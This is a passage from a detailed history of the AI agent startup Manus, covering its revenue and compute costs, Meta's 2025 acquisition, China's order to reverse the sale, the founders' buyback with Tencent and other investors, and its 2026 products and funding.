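These costs were large compared with sales. If monthly revenue rose steadily from zero at the end of March to $7.5 million in August and $10.4 million in December, the company took in about $53 million before the December announcement. Monica's sales would add a few million dollars. A token bill of $44 million would have left less than a fifth of the revenue for everything else, and a bill of $84 million would have meant a heavy loss. Traditional software companies keep 75 to 80 percent of their revenue after paying the direct costs of their service, according to TMTPost's *Manus重新独立，Agent之战换了打法*.

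TMTPost's *Manus浪子回头，还保住了20亿美元身价*, citing the Chinese outlet iFeng Finance, reported that spending on computing peaked at $500,000 in a day and that a shortage of advanced computing power delayed new features. The company's average daily revenue in December was about $340,000, so it lost money on such days. One peak is weak evidence of average spending, however, and the company has not published its profit margin.

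Free users added to these costs. Zhang said in the same talk that the waiting list had helped to control spending, which supports the suspicion that shortages of money as well as servers had limited access in March. Manus has to pay for the requests its users generate to other companies' models, and these were probably its largest expense. Sacra nevertheless wrote that Manus benefits from low marginal costs, because an additional user mainly generates such requests.

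### The claim to be the fastest

In the December announcement, Manus called itself "the fastest startup to go from $0 to $100M in the world" and said it had taken eight months. It was probably counting from the first subscriptions on 28 March, eight months and nineteen days before the announcement, rather than from the launch video. Martechvibe's *Manus Collaborates with Similarweb to Give AI Agents Digital Marketing Insight* was more careful, giving the time as "less than 9 months".

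The closest rival for the record was Lovable, a Swedish company whose product builds applications from a written description. Lovable launched in late November 2024 and announced $100 million in annual recurring revenue eight months later, in late July 2025. The announcement was believable because Sacra had previously estimated its annual recurring revenue at $84 million, growing by 36 percent a month. From launch to announcement, Lovable was more than a month faster than Manus. The times match only if the count for Manus starts when it began to charge.

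ChatGPT was faster than either. OpenAI began selling ChatGPT subscriptions in February 2023, and by October the company's revenue had reached an annual rate of $1.3 billion, according to The Information. Both OpenAI and Butterfly Effect had income from earlier products, so neither started from zero. Huxiu reported that Monica had reached an annual rate of more than $10 million before Manus existed, and a reader on Hacker News pointed out that the team was building on about ten years of earlier work. Counting from its first successful product, in March 2023, Butterfly Effect took well over two years.

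Manus did grow faster than most of its competitors, so "one of the fastest" would have been an accurate description. Cursor, which came out in 2023, took until the end of 2024 to reach $100 million, but then grew to $500 million by May 2025. Cognition was at $73 million in June 2025, fifteen months after it presented Devin, and the agent company Genspark was at $36 million that May.

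## The sale to Meta in December 2025 and its reversal in 2026

On 29 December 2025, twelve days after Manus reported $100 million in annual recurring revenue, Meta announced that it was buying the company. Four months later China ordered the two sides to undo the sale, and by September 2026 Manus was back with its founders and a group of mostly Chinese investors.

### The deal

Neither side published a price. Bloomberg's *Meta to Buy Manus, an AI Startup With Chinese Roots* (2025) put it at more than $2 billion. The Decoder's *Meta pays $3 billion for Manus AI* (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported $2.5 billion for the company and $500 million to retain its employees. The estimates are compatible because the $3 billion total includes the retention money. Manus had roughly 100 employees, so the retention money averaged about $5 million each, which suggests that Meta put a high value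 on keeping the team.

Meta and Manus reached an agreement in about ten days, according to Bloomberg's sources. Talks began in mid-December, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted to finish before the new year. Caixin's *Meta Acquires Chinese-Founded AI Agent Startup Manus* (2025) dates Meta's first contact to October or November, so the ten days probably cover only the serious negotiations. Even so, that was very little time to examine a group with companies in the Cayman Islands, Singapore, Hong Kong and Beijing.

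Manus was looking for new investors when Meta approached. It was already valued at around $2 billion, and one of its investors told Caixin that Meta's price was neither too high nor too low. Buyers normally pay extra for control of a company, so if the lower estimates of the price are right, Meta got Manus fairly cheaply. The earlier investors still did very well. If Kevin Xu's guess about Benchmark's stake was correct, the firm's $60 million had become about $240 million in eight months.

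Meta planned to use the agent in its consumer and business products, including its assistant, Meta AI. It had spent heavily on AI but had no successful agent of its own, and its Llama models had lost ground to those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Investors were asking when the spending would produce revenue, and Manus already had paying subscribers. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, praised the Manus team for work that critics had dismissed as a wrapper. His post, quoted in Neowin's *Meta acquires Manus AI, plans to integrate agents while keeping service independent* (2025), credited the team with "exploring the capability overhang of today's models", meaning the difference between what a model could do and what existing products get out of it.

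Xiao became a vice president at Meta. He was to report to Javier Olivan, the chief operating officer, rather than to Wang, which The Decoder took as a sign that Meta saw Manus as a product, not a research project. Manus still ran on models from Meta's competitors, but Meta was developing new models that could eventually have replaced them.

Manus gained a rich owner and access to the billions of people who use Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The company thought expanding around the world without such a partner would be difficult and expensive, according to the Wall Street Journal. It was already spending much of its revenue on models from companies that sold competing agents. In a post quoted by Fortune, Xiao wrote that the team could now build "at a scale we could never have envisioned". In Manus's announcement, he promised that the sale would not change "how Manus works or how decisions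 are made". The company would stay in Singapore and keep selling subscriptions.

Meta also promised that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would end its services and operations in China. The ownership promise addressed the main weakness left after the move to Singapore, which was that Manus still had Chinese shareholders. These terms made the deal easier to defend in Washington, but they also gave Beijing more reason to object. The Decoder reported that some Chinese officials had held up Manus as proof of the country's strength in AI and now worried that the United States was taking technology Chinese engineers had built.

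### The review, the travel limits and the order

China's commerce ministry announced on 8 January 2026 that it would examine the sale with other government departments. Its spokesman, He Yadong, said they would check whether the sale complied with the rules on export controls, technology imports and exports, and outbound investment, according to Caixin's *China to Review Meta’s Acquisition of AI Startup Manus* (2026). Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry comments on investigation of Meta's acquisition of Manus* (2026) adds that the spokesman reminded companies of their duties when they transfer data abroad or take part in cross-border mergers. He said the government supported international business that followed the law.

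In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, summoned Xiao and Ji, who both lived in Singapore, to Beijing. According to the Financial Times, as cited in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules and then told them not to leave the country. Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* (2026) noted that they could still travel within China.

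Chinese officials never confirmed the travel limits. A foreign ministry spokesman said he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026), and the commerce ministry gave a similar answer on 2 April. The Wall Street Journal described the instruction as guidance, not a formal ban, a distinction that a Chinese disputes lawyer noted in the Chambers article. The difference probably mattered little to Xiao and Ji, who would have taken a considerable risk by trying to leave. Meanwhile, their former staff kept working at Meta's Singapore office, Quartz (2026) reported.

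On 27 April, the NDRC announced in a single sentence that the office responsible for security reviews of foreign investment had prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and required the parties to withdraw from the deal. The NDRC did not mention Meta in the announcement and gave no reasons, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

Meta replied that the transaction had "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected "an appropriate resolution to the inquiry". It had taken the same position in March. Its case was reasonable, since it had bought a Singapore business whose founders, main offices and customers were all outside China. But Chinese law does not allow an appeal against a security review decision, and because the reasons were not published, Meta could not say which finding it disputed.

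Donald Trump was due to visit Beijing in May, and O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) describes the timing of the order as hardly accidental. The normal review timetable could also explain it. A review has three stages, of up to 15, 30 and 60 working days, and only the last can end in a prohibition. If officials began counting when the commerce ministry announced its inquiry, the order came after about 70 working days, well into the third stage.

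### Why a Singapore address did not settle the matter

The NDRC acted under rules on foreign investment that took effect in January 2021. They require a foreign investor to notify the government before taking control of a business in certain sensitive fields, including important information technology and key technologies. Control can mean owning more than half the shares or having a strong influence over the business. An investor that has already completed a prohibited deal must restore the situation that existed before it.

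Meta and Manus had almost certainly not waited for such a review. They went from serious talks to a completed sale in about two weeks, and the first stage of a review alone can take three weeks. They presumably thought the rules did not apply to an American company buying a Singaporean one.

The rules cover investments in China, including indirect ones. The Chambers article suggests that officials may have counted Meta's purchase of the Singapore company as an indirect investment. Engineers at a Beijing company partly owned by Xiao had built the early Manus, and the product, the technology and much of the team had then moved to Singapore. On this view, Manus was still the same Chinese project after the move.

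The lawyer's article relies heavily on the NDRC's wording, because the decision refers to a foreign acquisition of the Manus "project" and not to shares in a company. This part of the argument is weak because the official English version, in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), uses the phrase "the Manus acquisition project", where "project" means the purchase and not the product. The lawyer also concedes that the decision does not explain how the company's Chinese past brought the sale under the rules.

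Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, describes the principle as substance over form. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, thinks officials worried about losing technology, data and skilled people, and saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to escape regulation. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), by the staff of a commission that advises the US Congress on China, gives a similar reading. If these readings are right, the move made the company's position worse.

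Zhou's concern about people is the most convincing of the three, since most of the engineers who knew how to build Manus had come from China. The concern about technology is reasonable, but Ji had already published many of the company's methods, and Manus rented its most advanced component, the language model, mostly from American companies. The concern about data is the weakest, because Manus stored its data outside China and had blocked Chinese visitors since the summer of 2025, although it had some Chinese users before then.

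The weakness of the technology argument may also explain why officials used a security review instead of export controls. Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* (2026) reported that many lawyers and policy specialists had expected export controls. But according to the Chambers article, the most relevant entry in China's list of restricted technologies covers technologies such as speech recognition only when they are designed for Chinese or the languages of China's minorities. Manus mainly served foreigners. The security review gave officials much more freedom because they only had to find a threat to national security, not explain it.

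China could also put pressure on Xiao and Ji, who were Chinese citizens and were in China when the order came. Meta's apps are blocked there, but Chinese companies advertise on them to reach foreign customers. This advertising brought Meta $18 billion in 2024, according to the USCC staff. Manus was worth about a ninth of that. The staff wrote that Meta could face penalties or even criminal charges if it refused to comply.

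Singapore did not object when China blocked the deal. Its national development minister, Chee Hong Tat, said in July that China had broken no local law (China Economic Review, *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal*, 2026). He added that a technology company's home government decides, on national security grounds, whether the company may leave. This was bad news for other founders who hoped that Singapore would protect them.

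Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued that the order was not a ban on AI companies going abroad. That is a fair description, since the order stopped a sale but did not forbid the company to operate in Singapore. The account attributed the force of the decision to international competition in AI, which it said was entering "a white-hot stage". But other measures went further. The USCC staff reported that Beijing had told the AI company MiroMind not to relocate, and had given similar warnings to the model developers Moonshot and StepFun. Stricter rules on Chinese investment abroad followed on 1 July, according to *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block* (Cheng, 2026).

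The USCC staff called the Manus decision the first public use of the security review to block an investment in Chinese AI. On 4 November, the office that made the Manus decision told Japan's SoftBank that it could not buy the Chinese robotics business of the Swiss engineering group ABB, according to EconoTimes' *China Blocks SoftBank’s Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China*. That business was actually in China, so the case was legally much simpler, but it shows that the office also uses its powers against buyers who are not American.

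### The separation

Undoing the sale was harder than forbidding it, because Meta had completed the purchase in December and had already built Manus into some of its tools. O'Melveny compared the task to trying to "unscramble the eggs". According to the USCC staff, Meta would have to end the agreement, give up control of Manus, get its money back and destroy any data, technology and documents it had acquired. Meta could not return whatever its engineers had learned from working with the Manus team for months, and the USCC staff pointed out that the team had probably learned from Meta too.

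From the beginning of June, Meta shut Manus and its staff out of Meta's internal data systems. It also stopped its own employees from using Manus for internal projects, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). A memo told them to move existing projects to Meta's systems because the company was "sunsetting" Manus. This applied only inside Meta, and Manus continued to serve its own customers.

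The founders were then trying to raise $1 billion, half of what they needed to buy the company back. In July the Financial Times reported that a group of earlier investors planned to buy Manus at the $2 billion valuation Meta had agreed to. *Tencent in talks to become Manus' largest shareholder* (Dina, 2026) reported that Tencent would take the largest stake but would not control the company. HSG and ZhenFund would join the purchase, while some former investors would stay out.

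Benchmark, the American firm whose investment had helped to push Manus out of China, was one of the investors that did not return. Tencent, China's largest social media company, took over Benchmark's shares in the buyback and became the largest outside investor, according to *一天收到上千份简历，融资5亿美元，Manus北京大举招人* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅).

The buyers got a very good price, since they paid what Meta had paid even though Manus had grown several times larger since December. This follows from an order to restore the earlier situation, but it meant Meta had financed the company during months of fast growth and made no profit on it.

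On 11 August Manus told its users that, because of the separation, it would delete some users' data from the period since 29 December 2025, the day of the sale. Those users would lose access to their accounts for about two days. According to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026), they could back up their data on 23 August, Manus would delete it that day and the next, and they could restore it on 25 August.

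Manus deleted users' data and then let them restore it, probably to remove everything that had accumulated while Meta owned the company, as the order required, without destroying customers' work. A user who missed the one-day window for backups could still have lost eight months of work. Manus said only that it was separating from Meta and complying with the rules of certain jurisdictions.

On 1 September Manus announced that it was independent again. Xiao, Ji and Zhang remained in charge.

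### Manus in late 2026

The company released Manus 2.0 and a separate app called Cue on 28 September. Besides the new harness, the update added a tool for making videos and games, and a feature called Automations. Manus could previously start work by itself only at a set time, but it can now also start when something happens in a connected service, such as an email arriving or advertising figures changing, according to *Manus 2.0突然发布！挑战Meta Muse* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 智东西.

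Cue is an assistant for personal life. Each Cue agent has its own phone number, email address, payment method and cloud computer. It can answer calls and spend money within a limit the user sets. Several agents can divide up a job in a group chat. Xiao wrote that something with all of these and enough intelligence could perhaps be called a person.

The practical advantage is clearer, because an agent with a wallet and an email address has two of the things Manus lacked in March 2025, when it found a chicken sandwich for TechCrunch's reporter but could not buy it. They will not help if a restaurant's website blocks automated visitors, and they give a scammer who tricks the agent something to steal. Cue was free at launch but, like Manus in 2025, required an invitation code.

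On 8 October Butterfly Effect announced that it had raised more than $500 million. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund joined. 智东西's *超33亿元！Manus拿下国内Agent创企最大单笔融资，腾讯投了* (2026) called it the largest single investment in a Chinese start-up founded to build agents. TechNode's *Manus parent Butterfly Effect completes more than $500 million funding round* (2026) noted that the company did not disclose its valuation. In September Bloomberg had reported a planned valuation of $4 billion, twice the price of the buyback.

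Revenue had risen faster than the valuation. Huxiu, citing Caixin and The Information, reported annual recurring revenue of $400 million to $500 million at the end of June, up from about $100 million in December.

| Date | Valuation | Annual recurring revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale to Meta, December 2025 | $2 billion or more | $100 million | 20 or more |
| Buyback, summer 2026 | $2 billion | $400–500 million | 4 to 5 |
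| New investment, October 2026 | $4 billion (reported) | $400–500 million | 8 to 10 |

The last two rows use the June revenue because there is no later figure. Even after the valuation doubled, investors were paying at most half as much per dollar of revenue as Meta had. Stronger competition and the company's political troubles are both plausible reasons.

Growing from $100 million to between $400 million and $500 million in six and a half months requires monthly growth of 24 to 28 percent. This is much faster than the growth between August and December 2025, but it is consistent with what Anna Fang of ZhenFund told Caixin, that Manus had grown by 20 to 30 percent a month since its October update. ZhenFund is a shareholder, and the June figure comes from press reports, not published accounts. The June figure also predates the August interruption, so it does not show whether customers stayed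 through the separation.

The new ownership creates a problem with the suppliers of Manus's AI models. The founders and their Chinese investors now probably own most of Manus, so Anthropic's ban on sales to majority-Chinese companies seems to apply to it. Manus could operate without Claude, but Ji preferred it for programming, which is central to how the agent works. OpenAI and Google also restrict the use of their models in China, though a Singapore company with foreign customers is in a better position to keep using them.

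Manus is also returning to China. On the day it announced the investment, it advertised 17 jobs, all in Beijing, according to Huxiu. They included engineering roles working on the harness and on language models. Xiao said he had received more than a thousand CVs in a day after an earlier recruitment notice in September.

Manus 2.0 is for users abroad, but the company is assembling a team to develop a product for China. According to 可 (2026), in *Manus更新版本，发布智能助手Cue，并招募团队着手面向国内市场开发产品*, the company says its work with Chinese model developers is going well, though it has not named them. The plan resembles the Chinese version that Manus and Alibaba's Qwen team announced in March 2025 and abandoned that summer. The company may also reorganise to sell shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange, according to reports.

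Tencent's office agent WorkBuddy now leads the Chinese market with about 21 million visits a month, and ByteDance and Alibaba have built agents into software that many companies already use. All three can give agents away to make their other products more attractive, while Manus has to persuade people to pay for an agent alone. Tencent, one of Manus's strongest competitors, is now also its largest outside shareholder.

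Abroad, Manus faces agents that did not exist when it launched. Xiao gave OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork as examples. His answer to them is still a general agent. He compared it to a computer, which people buy mainly for work but would find rather dull if it could not also play videos and games.

Meta has become a rival too. Deutscher reported that it put more effort into developing its own agents after losing Manus, and the result was an app called Muse. Muse passed five million downloads in 22 days, more than the 4.5 million that Appfigures estimated for the Manus app in all of 2025. OpenAI responded to Muse with dots, an agent that stays on all day.
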